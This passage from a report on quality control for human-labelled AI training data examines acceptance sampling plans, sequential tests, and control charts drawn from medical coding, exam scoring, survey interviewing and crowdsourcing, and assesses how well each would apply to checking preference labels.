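The 52-item plan favors vendors and would accept three-quarters of the batches that our developer considers unacceptable. The 45-item plan rejects many good batches along with the bad ones. Only the 132-item plan produces the curve the developer wants, with a high chance of acceptance at a 1% error rate and a steep fall at higher rates. The ideal curve would drop vertically at the acceptable error rate, but achieving that requires checking every label.

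For large batches, the size of the sample matters far more than the share of the batch it covers. A sample of 132 is nearly as informative about 50,000 pairs as about 5,000. But a very small sample is nearly useless for a batch of any size. In the comments under *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1* (2014), Wheeler describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour, inspected six of them, and rejected them all if any of the six was bad. Output with 5% defects would have passed that check 74% of the time.

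### Stopping early

Double and sequential plans save work by letting the reviewer stop once the evidence is clear. For example, a reviewer who finds five errors in the first 20 labels doesn't need to check another 112.

In a double plan, the reviewer takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. For a batch of 1,000 items, *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single plan, which checks 134 items and allows three errors, with a double plan, which checks 88 items and, if needed, 88 more. Under the double plan, the reviewer accepts the batch if the first sample has no more than one error and rejects it if it has four or more. If it has two or three, the reviewer checks the second sample and accepts the batch if the two samples have four or fewer errors in total. The double plan accepts 98% of batches with 1% errors and 8% of those with 5% errors, much like the single plan. It takes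 106 checks on average at a 1% error rate, 131 at 3% and 113 at 5%.

Sequential plans take this further, and the reviewer decides after every label whether to accept, reject or continue. They use a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which keeps a running score. A wrong label adds $\log(p_r/p_a)$ to the score, and a right one adds $\log\big((1-p_r)/(1-p_a)\big)$, which is a small negative number. The stopping points are:

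$$\text{reject at } \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{accept at } \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The risk-adjusted CUSUM scores labels in a similar way, except that its score can't fall below zero because it never accepts anything.

In our example, each wrong label adds 1.61 to the score and each right one subtracts 0.041. The reviewer rejects the batch if the score reaches 2.89 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.25. If every label is right, the reviewer can accept the batch after 55 labels. One error delays acceptance until the 95th label, and two errors in the first nine labels lead to rejection. By Wald's approximation, the reviewer checks about 80 labels on average when the error rate is 1% and about 60 when it is 5%, compared with 132 under the single plan. But the number of labels checked has no maximum, and with an error rate near 2.5% the score can stay between the two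 limits for a long time. The usual remedy is to stop at the single plan's sample size and apply its limit on errors.

### Acceptance sampling on annotated datasets

The main study of these plans for annotation is by Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, who believe it to be the first. They assume that reviewers check small batches and never check the same label twice. For a batch of $N$ labels with $D$ errors, the chance of acceptance then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

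$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The binomial formula is a good approximation when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch. For larger samples, it doesn't account for how much the reviewer has learned about the batch by checking a large part of it, so it often gives a larger sample size than necessary.

The study uses two settings for batches of 1,000 items. The strict setting has error rates of 1% and 3%, with risks of $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$. The relaxed setting has error rates of 2% and 5%, with risks of $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$. Solving the inequalities for these values gives a strict plan of 360 items with seven errors allowed, and a relaxed plan of 175 items with six allowed.

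The published plans are larger. The strict one has 428 items and allows eight errors, which matches a $\beta$ of 5% rather than the stated 10%. The relaxed one also allows eight errors, and its sample size is given as 425. That must be a mistake, because the study's chart of sample sizes ends at 350. For the relaxed plan, the calculation gives 245 items if $\beta$ is 10%, which is again half the stated value. The study's plans therefore seem to protect developers more than its stated settings require, but they also require more checking. Even with the corrected sample size of 360, a reviewer using the strict plan must check over a third of the batch.

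Klie and colleagues compare these plans with the more familiar approach of estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. They recommend the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every error rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely. The textbook normal approximation is unreliable when errors are rare. If a reviewer finds no errors in 45 labels from a large batch, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the whole batch were certain to be free of errors. The exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.9%.

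Small samples give very rough estimates of a batch's error rate. For a batch of 1,000 labels with 5% errors, checking 100 labels gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and checking 200 gives 2.75. With 10% errors, the margins are 5.5 and 3.75 points. Planning the sample size also requires guessing the error rate, and if the guess is too low, the interval will be wider than intended.

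The study requires a margin of one point in the strict setting and two in the relaxed one. At these margins, estimation almost always takes the most checks, about twice as many as a sequential plan with a cut-off. The claim that acceptance sampling can reduce checking by up to half with "the same statistical guarantees" is based on this comparison.

The guarantees differ, though. With an interval of one percentage point either way, the developer could tell whether the error rate is nearer 2% or 4%, while the strict plan only has to separate 1% from 3%. The size of the saving therefore depends partly on the interval width used in the study. Comparing sequential plans with single plans is fairer, because both separate the same error rates with the same risks.

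### Simulations on two datasets

The study also simulates inspection of two public datasets whose errors other researchers had already catalogued. CoNLL 2003 marks names in text, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences (6.42%) contain a mistake. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 499 of its 24,799 labels (2.01%) are wrong. The next table shows the average number of items checked over 1,000 runs.

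| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan, both samples completed | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double plan, second sample cut short | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential plan, no cut-off | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential plan with cut-off | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Interval, assuming the acceptable error rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
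| Interval, assuming the unacceptable error rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

The plans correctly rejected CoNLL almost every time because its error rate is above both unacceptable rates. Under the strict setting, the sequential plan needed 84% fewer checks than the single plan. Early stopping was easiest here because the error rate was more than twice the unacceptable rate.

IMDB is harder to judge because its error rate is midway between the strict thresholds, where a plan guarantees neither acceptance nor rejection. The results under those thresholds were inconclusive, and the sequential plan with a cut-off needed only 32% fewer checks than the single plan. Under the relaxed setting, most plans usually accepted the dataset, whose error rate is almost exactly the acceptable 2%. Estimation doesn't always take more checks than the single plan, since one of the two intervals needed fewer.

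The sequential plan without a cut-off was an exception in the relaxed setting, averaging 620 checks and often failing to accept the dataset. By Wald's approximation, it should have needed fewer than 200 checks at that error rate and accepted the dataset about 95% of the time. A fault in the software or the simulation seems a more likely explanation than a weakness of the method.

Batch size also matters in the single plans. The strict plan's sample grows from 428 items to 585 for CoNLL and 682 for IMDB, though the study describes the effect of batches larger than 1,000 as minor. Developers still have a reason to use large batches, because the number of checks per label falls steeply. But each decision then affects more labels, and problems are discovered later.

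Klie and colleagues concede that their results are theoretical and that nobody has yet tried the plans in a real annotation project. The simulations don't replace such a trial, because they draw from finished datasets with known errors, so no reviewer had to judge anything. Klie and colleagues also concede that sequential plans save little when error rates often fall between the two thresholds. Such rates may be common, since a vendor has little reason to do much better than the contract requires.

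Their third concession, that errors have to be independent, is probably stronger than necessary. If a reviewer picks individual labels at random from a finished batch, the hypergeometric formula holds even when one annotator made all the mistakes in a single afternoon. It can fail when the reviewer picks labels in groups, for instance by checking every pair built from the same prompt. Klie and colleagues avoid this with CoNLL by sampling whole sentences and counting a sentence as wrong if any name in it is wrong.

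Vendors already offer sampling inspection, without waiting for field trials. DataForce's *Introducing QC Sampling for AI Training Data Quality* advertises random pass-or-fail checks of annotation work but offers no data on how well they perform. Customers set a confidence level, a margin of error and a quality threshold. These are mostly inputs for an estimate and don't directly determine the chance that a bad batch passes.

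### What a pass does not tell the developer

If a reviewer finds three errors in 132 labels and accepts the batch, the exact 95% interval for the batch's error rate runs from 0.5% to 6.5%, so the rate could be better than the acceptable rate or worse than the unacceptable one. A sequential plan provides even less data for an estimate because it stops as soon as it is clear whether to accept the batch. If the developer needs an error rate, for example to report with the dataset, the sample has to be large enough to estimate it.

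$\beta$ is the chance that a bad batch is accepted, which is easy to confuse with the chance that an accepted batch is bad. Klie and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below $p_a$ "with a chance of β". The share of accepted batches that are bad also depends on what the vendor sends. If one batch in ten has 5% errors and the others have 1%, about 1% of the batches that pass the 132-item plan will be bad. If half of the vendor's batches are bad, the figure is 9%.

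An ISO technical report describes sampling plans that limit the risk for the single batch under inspection. A buyer can use past experience with the producer when applying these plans. For annotation, that would mean checking more labels from a new vendor than from one with a long record of good batches.

### What happens after a rejection

If the developer discards rejected batches, sampling can improve the data only when some batches are better than others. Suppose the annotators are stable and every label has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. The 132-item plan would accept 44% of batches and reject 56%, but the rejected batches would differ only in having more errors in their samples. The unchecked labels would have the same average error rate in both groups. This is Deming's common-cause problem again, and accepting or rejecting batches can't fix it. Sampling is more useful when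 a special cause, such as a badly trained group of recruits, has raised the error rate in only some batches.

Sending a rejected batch back achieves nothing unless the vendor changes something. A batch with 5% errors has a one-in-ten chance of passing each time the vendor resubmits it, so it will more likely than not pass within seven attempts.

Rework does improve the data. In what manufacturers call rectifying inspection, reviewers check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. NIST gives formulas for the average error rate after this process, AOQ, and for the average number of items checked per batch, ATI. Here $P_a$ is the probability of acceptance:

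$$\text{AOQ} = \frac{P_a\,p\,(N-n)}{N}, \qquad \text{ATI} = n + (1-P_a)(N-n)$$

NIST gives an example with batches of 10,000 items and a plan that samples 52 items from each batch. When 3% of incoming items are bad, 2.8% are still bad after inspection, because most batches pass unchanged. When 10% are bad, only 2.2% remain bad, because most batches are rejected and reviewers check and repair them in full. The worst result is 3.7%, which occurs when 6% of incoming items are bad. Rework therefore limits the long-run average error rate, however poor the incoming work is, although a single accepted batch can still exceed that limit.

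This requires a great deal of checking. In NIST's example, the average number of items checked per batch rises from about 750 at a 3% error rate to about 7,800 at 10%. Under the 132-item plan, with weekly batches of 5,000 preference pairs, reviewers would have to check an average of nearly 2,900 pairs a week if the vendor's error rate stayed at 3%. Rework would reduce the error rate to 1.3%, but a developer paying for that much checking every week might do better to spend some of the money on clearer guidelines. The formulas also assume that reviewers correct every error they see, but correcting a preference label may only mean replacing one person's choice with another's.

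Sampling can influence annotators indirectly, by making bad work expensive for the vendor. Switching rules increase this pressure. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a scheme in which the reviewer checks 20 items per batch and normally accepts a batch with at most one error. After a rejection, the reviewer allows no errors until a batch passes. Over the long run, a vendor with 2% errors has 92% of its batches accepted, compared with 94% under the normal rule alone. For a vendor with 8% errors, acceptance falls from 52% to 28%, with no increase in sample size. These are long-run averages, and a contract with six weekly deliveries leaves little time for the rules to take effect.

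Large buyers can ask for evidence about the production process as well as good batches. In the early 1980s, Ford required its suppliers to show that their processes were in statistical control. When a reader suggested that suppliers send a chart of the production run with each batch, Wheeler agreed, replying that judging a batch afterwards is never as good as knowing what happened while it was being made. A developer could ask an annotation vendor for its control charts and a record of changes to the team and guidelines, and use sampling to check that the labels match what the vendor reports.

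## Records from medical coding, exam scoring and survey interviewing

Statistical agencies inspected samples of human judgments long before AI developers needed labels. The longest record comes from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), whose medical coders assign a number from a standard list to each condition on death certificates and hospital records. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) describes how the center checked their work.

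One production coder handled each batch, and a batch of death records held about 2,500 to 3,000. The center used acceptance sampling rather than control charts. Harris notes that people seldom go back to correct bad work from a process that has gone out of control, whereas the center recoded every batch it rejected.

### Three coders and a majority

Under three-way independent verification, two more coders each coded the same sample from the batch without seeing anyone else's codes. A computer then matched the three sets. The center treated a code as correct if at least two of the three coders had chosen it, and recorded an error for any coder who had chosen a different one. If the production coder's error rate exceeded the acceptable level, the center had the whole batch recoded and checked again.

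This method needs no answer key, but it assumes that each condition has only one valid code. Harris and a colleague had tested that assumption on death records and found that a medical description led to a unique code 98% of the time. All three coders agreed in 90.3% of cases, and their shared code was correct 98.5% of the time. The coders split two to one in just over 8% of cases, and the majority code was correct slightly under 80% of the time. Across both groups, the majority code was correct in about 97% of cases.

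In about a fifth of the splits, the majority had picked the wrong code, but the center still counted the error against the third coder, who may have been right. This hardly affects a decision about a batch of thousands of records, but it could be unfair to a coder whose job depends on a handful of disagreements.

Three annotators choosing between two answers would, by coincidence, produce almost the same percentages if each independently picked the right answer 80% of the time. Their unanimous choices would be right 98.5% of the time and their two-to-one choices 80% of the time. But they would be unanimous on only 52% of pairs, so the majority would be right about 90% of the time overall instead of 97%.

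Carelessness is also harder to detect when there are only two options. Medical coders who guess from a long list will almost never match, whereas three annotators who choose at random will always produce a majority and will be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability can improve on a simple majority, but agreement at NCHS was informative partly because there were so many wrong codes a coder could choose.

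### Cheaper checking, slower detection

By the early 1980s the center had to reduce its staff, and it seemed possible to make some of the cuts in quality control. The center had already tested a form of sequential sampling on hospital records, decades before Klie and colleagues proposed it for annotation. Two checkers were each coding 250 items per batch, 500 in total. In theory, a sequential plan would have needed only 61 on average, almost 88% fewer.

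The test exposed problems that simulations on finished datasets can miss. Sequential inspection normally takes items in the order workers produce them, but coding errors are not spread randomly through a batch, so the first items can be misleading. Stopping early also gives later items no chance of selection, so the error rate cannot be estimated without bias. The center solved both problems by drawing each sample from the entire batch and deciding only at the end of each stage, though this saved less work. It still looked for an alternative because an efficient sequential plan required checkers who could see the original code. Today, software that compares two independent labels as soon as the second arrives should remove most of that obstacle.

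In 1982 the center switched its three major medical coding operations to two-way verification. One checker coded the sample independently, and a third coder looked only at the cases where the two codes differed. The earlier study suggested this would reduce accuracy only slightly. If each coder is equally likely to be the odd one out in a two-to-one split, dropping one checker turns a third of the splits into agreements. More than 93% of cases would then need no third coder, and Harris estimated that the final codes would be right about 97% of the time.

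The center also reduced its samples. For death records, it replaced a plan that checked 900 items and allowed 45 errors with one that checked 90 and allowed seven. Together, the two changes cut the resources used each year to measure quality in the three operations by 75%. The table shows how often each plan would accept a batch.

| True error rate | 900 items, 45 errors allowed | 90 items, seven allowed |
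|---|---|---|
| 4% | 94% | 97% |
| 6% | 11% | 83% |
| 10% | Almost never | 30% |

The average error rate was between 2.8% and 3.0% in each year from 1980 to 1982, so both plans would pass nearly all normal work. But if the rate doubled to 6% and stayed there, the original plan would reject the next batch 89% of the time. The smaller plan would take an average of about six batches to reject one, and by then coders would have processed about 15,000 to 18,000 death records. Harris acknowledges that the smaller plan detects deterioration more slowly, but justifies it by the coders' years of high-quality work. A new annotation team has no such history, so copying the smaller plan would be risky.

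### Reviewers who see the original code

These acceptance rates hold only if the checker finds every error. That is more likely when checkers work independently than in what Harris calls dependent verification, where a reviewer sees the production coder's answer and decides whether it is right. Studies at NCHS and the US Census Bureau found that such reviewers were biased towards the original code. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, though they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one.

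If the true error rate is $p$ and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the errors, the sampling plan responds to an apparent error rate of:

$$p(1-m)$$

Harris calculates the effect for the plan that checks 90 items and allows seven errors. When 14% of a batch is wrong, a reviewer who finds every error accepts the batch 5% of the time. A reviewer who misses half the errors sees an error rate of 7% and accepts the batch 71% of the time. At the worst reported miss rate, 70%, the apparent error rate would be 4.2%, and the same calculation gives a 96% chance of acceptance. When the true error rate is below about 4%, the reviewer's bias makes almost no difference to whether a batch is accepted, so a team may not notice the bias until the work deteriorates.

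Dependent checking works better for facts that require no judgment, such as a person's sex, age or place of birth. Harris reports that independent checking is much more accurate for medical coding, which requires extensive training. Preference labels involve at least as much judgment as medical coding, so a reviewer who can see an annotator's choices may well accept too many bad ones.

Inspection errors also affect decisions about individual workers. George Minton, a mathematical statistician at the Census Bureau, devised three rules for deciding whether a coder, typist or keypuncher was meeting quality standards. Any such rule depends on the inspector's count of errors, so a coder with a 10% error rate would appear to have a rate of 3% if the inspector missed 70% of the errors.

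Despite this evidence, most inspections at the Census Bureau were still dependent in 1984, mainly because independent ones cost more. That year, Cevis and Peregoy's *An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area* described how the bureau checked its business surveys. Most of the bureau's written procedures recommended inspectors from outside the production unit, or at least the unit's most experienced staff, but managers often ignored this advice. Data-entry units instead rotated their ordinary staff through inspection, partly because inspectors could not earn production bonuses and rotation gave everyone a chance at them. Cevis and Peregoy also warned against skipping checks when work piles up, because errors are more likely then.

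The bureau had found a cheaper form of independent inspection for some of its computerised work. A second clerk processed a sample of businesses from scratch, and the computer compared the two results field by field before releasing the batch or deleting it for rework. Analysts resolved the hardest cases, which the clerks could not, but nobody inspected the analysts' work because it was too complex.

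Independent review should add relatively less work for preference pairs than for medical codes. Checking a medical code is quicker than finding it, so hiding the original code creates extra work. A reviewer of a preference pair has to read the prompt and both answers whether or not the label is hidden, so hiding it adds only the work of resolving disagreements.

### When the experts disagree

Death records suited the majority rule unusually well. Coding people's jobs from short written descriptions is harder. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, says that error rates of 10% to 20% are not uncommon for occupation and industry. Experts often disagree about the true code, so evaluators may have to define it as the code that most experts on a panel choose.

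This makes it possible to calculate an error rate, but the panel can still be wrong. Expert coders supplied the "true" codes for an evaluation of Sweden's 1970 census. When five expert coders coded the same material twice, they contradicted themselves so often that Lyberg calls the result disturbing. Lyberg mentions cases in which a coder changed more than 10% of the codes on a second attempt. The chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less consistent, failing to repeat about a third of their choices after three days.

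A small number of coding errors can badly distort measurements of change. An early study of Sweden's labour-force survey found that coding errors had produced 60% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups. Few people change occupation between two surveys, so even a modest number of errors can exceed the number of real moves. A developer who collects repeated labels to see whether people's preferences have shifted has the same problem.

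Lyberg's definition of an error is useful for annotation. Suppose a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on a census form. A coder who assigns the code for brain surgeon has coded correctly, because the coder's job is to classify the description on the form, and someone else must deal with the false answer. A reviewer can therefore check the coder without investigating the dentist. A developer could similarly ask whether a label follows the written guidelines, which a reviewer can often judge, instead of whether the chosen answer is better. The guidelines themselves would need a separate review.

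Between the 1970 and 1975 Swedish censuses, the error rate for coding occupation fell from 13.5% to almost 8%, and the rates for all the other variables also fell. Lyberg suspects that each coder in 1970 had too many variables to handle, and the 1975 census had fewer. Other things may also have changed in those five years, but overloading coders is the kind of common cause that Deming wanted managers to fix.

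Survey organisations later tried to build such improvements into routine work. Biemer and Caspar (1994), in *Continuous quality improvement for survey operations*, argue that inspection has serious drawbacks. For industry and occupation coding, they tested an alternative that aimed to keep lowering the error rate throughout the operation. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C3* now requires staff to define errors and accuracy levels before coding starts. They must also monitor the results and correct problems, for example by finding the causes of systematic errors, retraining coders or updating reference materials.

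### Charts for exam raters

Exam scoring is closer to preference labelling than medical coding is, because raters judge the quality of an answer. But they use a rubric that defines each score, and the organisation can hold them to it. The usual worry is drift, where raters gradually become stricter or more lenient while the rubric stays the same. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some raters' accuracy changed as they scored a US Advanced Placement English exam in 2002.

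Omar (2010), in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*, applied Shewhart charts to this problem, after earlier work in educational measurement had explored only the CUSUM. Omar charted the mean and standard deviation of the ratings separately and illustrated both charts with real and simulated data. A rater who becomes stricter lowers the mean, while one who starts giving nearly everybody a middling score may leave the mean unchanged but reduce the standard deviation. Agreement rates would miss any drift that all the raters share. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, they also cannot show how much inaccuracy there is or what type it is.

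Comparing human scores with automated ones can help show whether raters have changed. ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, has used automated scoring alongside human raters. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, investigated several ways to monitor both kinds of essay score for changes in severity. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, did similar work on speech with Shewhart charts. If human scores fall while an unchanged scoring program's scores for the same answers stay level, the raters have probably become stricter. If both fall, the answers may be worse. The comparison works even if the program is inaccurate, as long as its errors stay roughly constant when the answers change.

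Maryland used control charts in a real testing programme rather than a demonstration. Its exam covered six subjects in three grades, and students answered every question in their own words. A contractor converted each year's results to a common scale. From 2001, a university research centre charted statistics from the contractor's work, and a panel of outside experts used the charts to help decide whether to recommend accepting that work. One group of charts compared the current raters with the previous year's raters on the same papers. The panel received only the results that fell outside the charts' limits, and the centre's work cost less than $20,000.

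Schafer and colleagues describe five of the signals from 2001. Only 11% of third-graders had received the lowest possible writing score, against an average of about 23%, and the panel welcomed this as probable progress. It took no action on a slightly high measurement error in language usage. The share of top scores in eighth-grade science seemed to have settled at a new level, but this might have been an artefact, so the panel decided to watch it. An eighth-grade reading form had become less reliable. Another form was even less reliable but produced no signal, because its limits were based on its own history. In third-grade mathematics, the average scores on three randomly assigned forms differed more than usual, and the panel never found out why.

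Some unexplained signals are inevitable with so short a baseline. The data began in 1996, so the limits for 2001 rested on five earlier years. If both the centre line and the standard deviation come from five normally distributed values, a new point from an unchanged process will fall outside the three-sigma limits about 5% of the time, instead of the textbook 0.27%. Schafer and colleagues list 34 kinds of statistic for each of 18 combinations of grade and subject, which makes at least 612 charts. At 5%, about 30 of them would signal every year even if nothing had changed.

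The charts helped the panel concentrate on unusual results, at a modest cost. But none of the five examples shows that the charts caught a serious scoring failure, and the most favourable one seems to reflect better teaching. Schafer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet established how much data such charts need in education.

### Scoring old answers again

Maryland's comparison of old and new raters avoids the problem of changing material, because both groups score the same papers. Testing organisations call this trend scoring. They have raters rescore answers from an earlier occasion and compare the two sets of scores.

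Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of answers to rescore can distort the result. Organisations often rescore an equal number of answers from each score level so that rare scores are well represented. The usual test, a paired *t*-test, compares the average new and old scores. With such a sample, it can indicate drift even when the raters haven't changed.

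The failure rate on a pass-or-fail exam can stay the same even when raters disagree about individual answers. Suppose raters fail 20% of answers and their judgments are slightly inconsistent. A second rater passes 40% of the failed answers and fails 10% of the passed ones. Out of every 100 answers, eight change from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail, so the failure rate stays at 20%.

Suppose the organisation rescores 50 failed and 50 passed answers a year later, with no change in how raters judge. Twenty of the failed answers now pass and five of the passed answers now fail, so the pass rate in the sample rises from 50% to 65%. The paired *t*-statistic is about 3.1, which most people would take as strong evidence that the raters had become more lenient.

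Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by comparing answers with the same original score. Some answers must have been scored twice on the first occasion, to show how inconsistent the original raters already were. In the example, 40% of failed answers passed on a second reading in the first year, and 40% (20 of 50) passed a year later. Among passed answers, 10% failed on rescoring in each year, so there is no sign of drift. A weighted combination of these comparisons gives one test for the whole exam.

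They simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 datasets of 50 to 1,000 answers for each. The paired test controlled false alarms only when the sample matched the original distribution of scores. Its false-alarm rate was far too high when the sample had equal numbers from each score level. Their conditional tests averaged false-alarm rates of 1% to 2% with every type of sample, and the best version detected the simulated changes 79% of the time on average. Detection was much weaker for small shifts in samples of 50. The study used no real scores, and its simulated score distributions tended to be symmetric, so the detection rate is only a rough guide.

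A proportional sample would allow the ordinary test but isn't always practical. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress selects some answers in proportion and some in equal numbers, partly so that trainers have enough examples of rare scores to diagnose mistakes. An annotation team might also want to recheck rare kinds of label, such as refusals that annotators preferred to an answer, and would then need the conditional test.

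Rescoring is probably the exam method that transfers best to preference data, because it can detect change even if the original scores were wrong. A developer could mix some of the first week's pairs into the fifth week's batch, with the old labels hidden. A shift in exam scores is a fault because raters are supposed to apply the same rubric every year, but a shift in preference labels may reflect a genuine change in preferences.

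### Interviewers and the answers they record

Survey organisations monitor interviewers without knowing the correct answers, because only the respondent knows them. Peng and Feld (2011), in *Quality Control in Telephone Survey Interviewer Monitoring*, propose charting interview length, which is easy to record, affects the cost of a survey and may reflect the rapport between interviewer and respondent. They worked with D3 Systems, a company that ran monthly surveys in the Middle East and usually checked its interviewers only after fieldwork ended.

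Their example starts with a baseline of 40 hourly samples of five interviews each. The chart signals at the 34th sample because new interviewers are taking longer. With that sample removed, the control limits for average interview length are 17.7 and 24.8 minutes. An EWMA chart then monitors new interviews and signals at the fourth sample. People were ending interviews abruptly when called during prayer hours, so the company reschedules the calls.

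Peng and Feld simulated these data by manually altering real interview lengths to illustrate the method, and they describe the episode with the new interviewers as hypothetical. The example shows how an organisation could use the charts, but it provides no evidence that they improved a survey. Even with real data, interview length would measure quality only indirectly, since an interviewer can take the usual time and still misread the questions.

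*Comparing Estimates and Item Nonresponse Rates of Interviewers* (Sirkis, 2012) applies control charts to real interviews from the US National Health Interview Survey from 2008 to 2010. The charts tracked the answers recorded by about 650 interviewers, such as how often people said they had never had a pneumonia shot, and how often they declined to state their income or didn't know it. An interviewer might record too many "no" answers to skip the follow-up questions. A very low rate of missing answers can also be suspicious, because the interviewer may be making answers up.

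These figures vary with the neighbourhood as well as the interviewer. Sirkis therefore grouped census tracts by nine characteristics, including poverty, vacant housing and the share of residents under 18, and compared interviewers only with colleagues from the same regional office who worked in similar areas. A control chart then shows whether each group has changed over time, a second chart compares its interviewers within the current month, and any interviewer outside the second chart's limits gets an individual chart covering the whole period.

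This is a practical way to monitor people when there is no answer key, provided the groups are comparable. Even then, an interviewer whose results stand out may only have met unusual respondents.

Sirkis presents the work as a demonstration and treats December 2010 as the current month. To get a stable baseline, Sirkis removed extreme interviews or interviewers until every point was within the limits. A real application would normally find a cause for each outlier before removing it. Because Sirkis skipped this step, the limits may be too narrow, in which case ordinary variation will later produce false alarms.

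The monthly comparisons also used very little data. In one example, each interviewer had 3 to 12 interviews, and an average of 19% of income answers were missing. An ordinary three-sigma chart would flag an interviewer with five interviews only if at least four had no income answer.

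## Published practice in crowdsourcing and preference collection

Crowdsourcing platforms record who produced each label and when, and many annotators repeat the same short task thousands of times. Process control should therefore suit crowdwork better than it suits exams or surveys. Yet few researchers have explicitly applied control limits or sampling plans to crowdwork, and most of their evidence comes from simulations. Developers have published many procedures for checking preference data, but most screen annotators beforehand or filter labels afterwards.

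### Continuous sampling on Mechanical Turk

Kern, Thies and Satzger (2010), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human-based Electronic Services*, adapted a factory sampling plan for items that arrive one at a time rather than in batches. The requester starts by inspecting every label from an annotator. After $i$ correct labels in a row, the requester inspects only a random fraction $f$, and one wrong label brings back full inspection. Suppose the annotator's error rate is $p$ and inspectors find and correct every error they come across. In the long run, the share of labels they inspect (AFI) and the share of final labels that are wrong (AOQ) are:

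$$\text{AFI} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)(1-p)^i}, \qquad \text{AOQ} = p\,(1 - \text{AFI})$$

In one of their settings, $i$ = 6 and $f$ = 0.249, the requester would inspect a larger share of labels from annotators who make more errors. For an annotator with a 2% error rate, the requester would inspect 27% of labels, and the error rate would fall to 1.5%. For one with a 30% error rate, the requester would inspect 74%, and the error rate would fall to 7.9%.

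Other annotators served as inspectors, repeating the same task until a weighted vote, which gave more influence to people with better records, put the probability of one answer above 99%. Unresolved tasks went back to the requester.

To test the plan, Kern and colleagues paid 36 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, to type out 1,176 handwritten words. They collected ten labels for each word, 11,760 in all, for $176.40. They then simulated the inspection on these labels. With a target of at most 5% errors, the simulation averaged 4.9% errors over ten runs and used 1.52 labels per word. Inspecting every word with the weighted vote took 2.25 labels per word and got 98.4% of the words right, slightly better than a simple majority of nine annotators.

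Some annotators' error rates could exceed the 5% target. By the long-run formula, the same settings would let through 8.9% errors from someone who got 22% of words wrong. A stricter target of 2.5% failed because, in several cases, most annotators read a word as "five" when the writer had written "fine", and extra votes could not correct a mistake that most voters shared. Voting on preference pairs would fail in the same way if annotators shared a bias towards long answers, and there would be no writer's intended word to check the result against.

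### Behaviour as an early warning

*Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Feldman and Bernstein, 2014), a two-page work-in-progress paper for the crowdsourcing conference HCOMP, explicitly borrows from statistical process control. Feldman and Bernstein tested whether fifteen behavioural traces could reveal a drop in quality as it happened. These traces are records of what someone does during a task, such as clicks or pauses, and software can collect them without knowing the right answer.

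The abstract reports "high potential" from preliminary results but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. With three-sigma limits on fifteen independent traces, about 4% of time points would have at least one false alarm.

The idea has had little direct influence. Feldman and Bernstein's publication has two citations in Scopus, a large research index, according to Ben-Gurion University's publication record. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, by Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, later used behavioural traces to predict which labels are correct, an approach closer to a label-noise method than to a control chart.

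### Control limits for individual annotators

Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2017), in *An online statistical quality control framework for performance management in crowdsourcing*, went further by using control limits to decide who keeps working. Their abstract describes an evaluation on a real dataset rather than managing people while they work. Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2019), in *Quality Management of Workers in an In-House Crowdsourcing-Based Framework*, set out a version for a contact centre, where customer service staff label pairs of customer records as duplicate, possibly duplicate or not duplicate.

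The first step is to estimate each person's error rate from gold questions and agreement with colleagues. In one example, three annotators label the same 20 pairs of records. Annotators 1 and 2 match on 15 pairs, 1 and 3 on 13, and 2 and 3 on 16. If $a_{12}$ is the agreement rate between annotators 1 and 2, and so on, annotator 1's error rate is:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{(a_{12}-\frac{1}{2})(a_{13}-\frac{1}{2})}{2\,(a_{23}-\frac{1}{2})}}$$

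With agreement rates of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.80, the formula gives an error rate of 0.25 for one annotator. Three agreement rates are enough to solve for three unknown error rates, provided that the annotators make mistakes independently. To use the gold questions as well, Saberi and colleagues calculate how often the annotators should agree given their errors on those questions. They average these expected rates with the observed ones before applying the formula, which raises the estimate to 0.27.

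Twenty pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. If annotators 2 and 3 had matched on 14 pairs instead of 16, annotator 1's estimated error would have fallen from 25% to 19%, without any change in annotator 1's agreement with either colleague. The formula also assumes that two people who are both wrong gave the same answer, which is always true with two options but not with the three that the staff have. Preference pairs would fit the formula better in this respect, but they often have no right answer.

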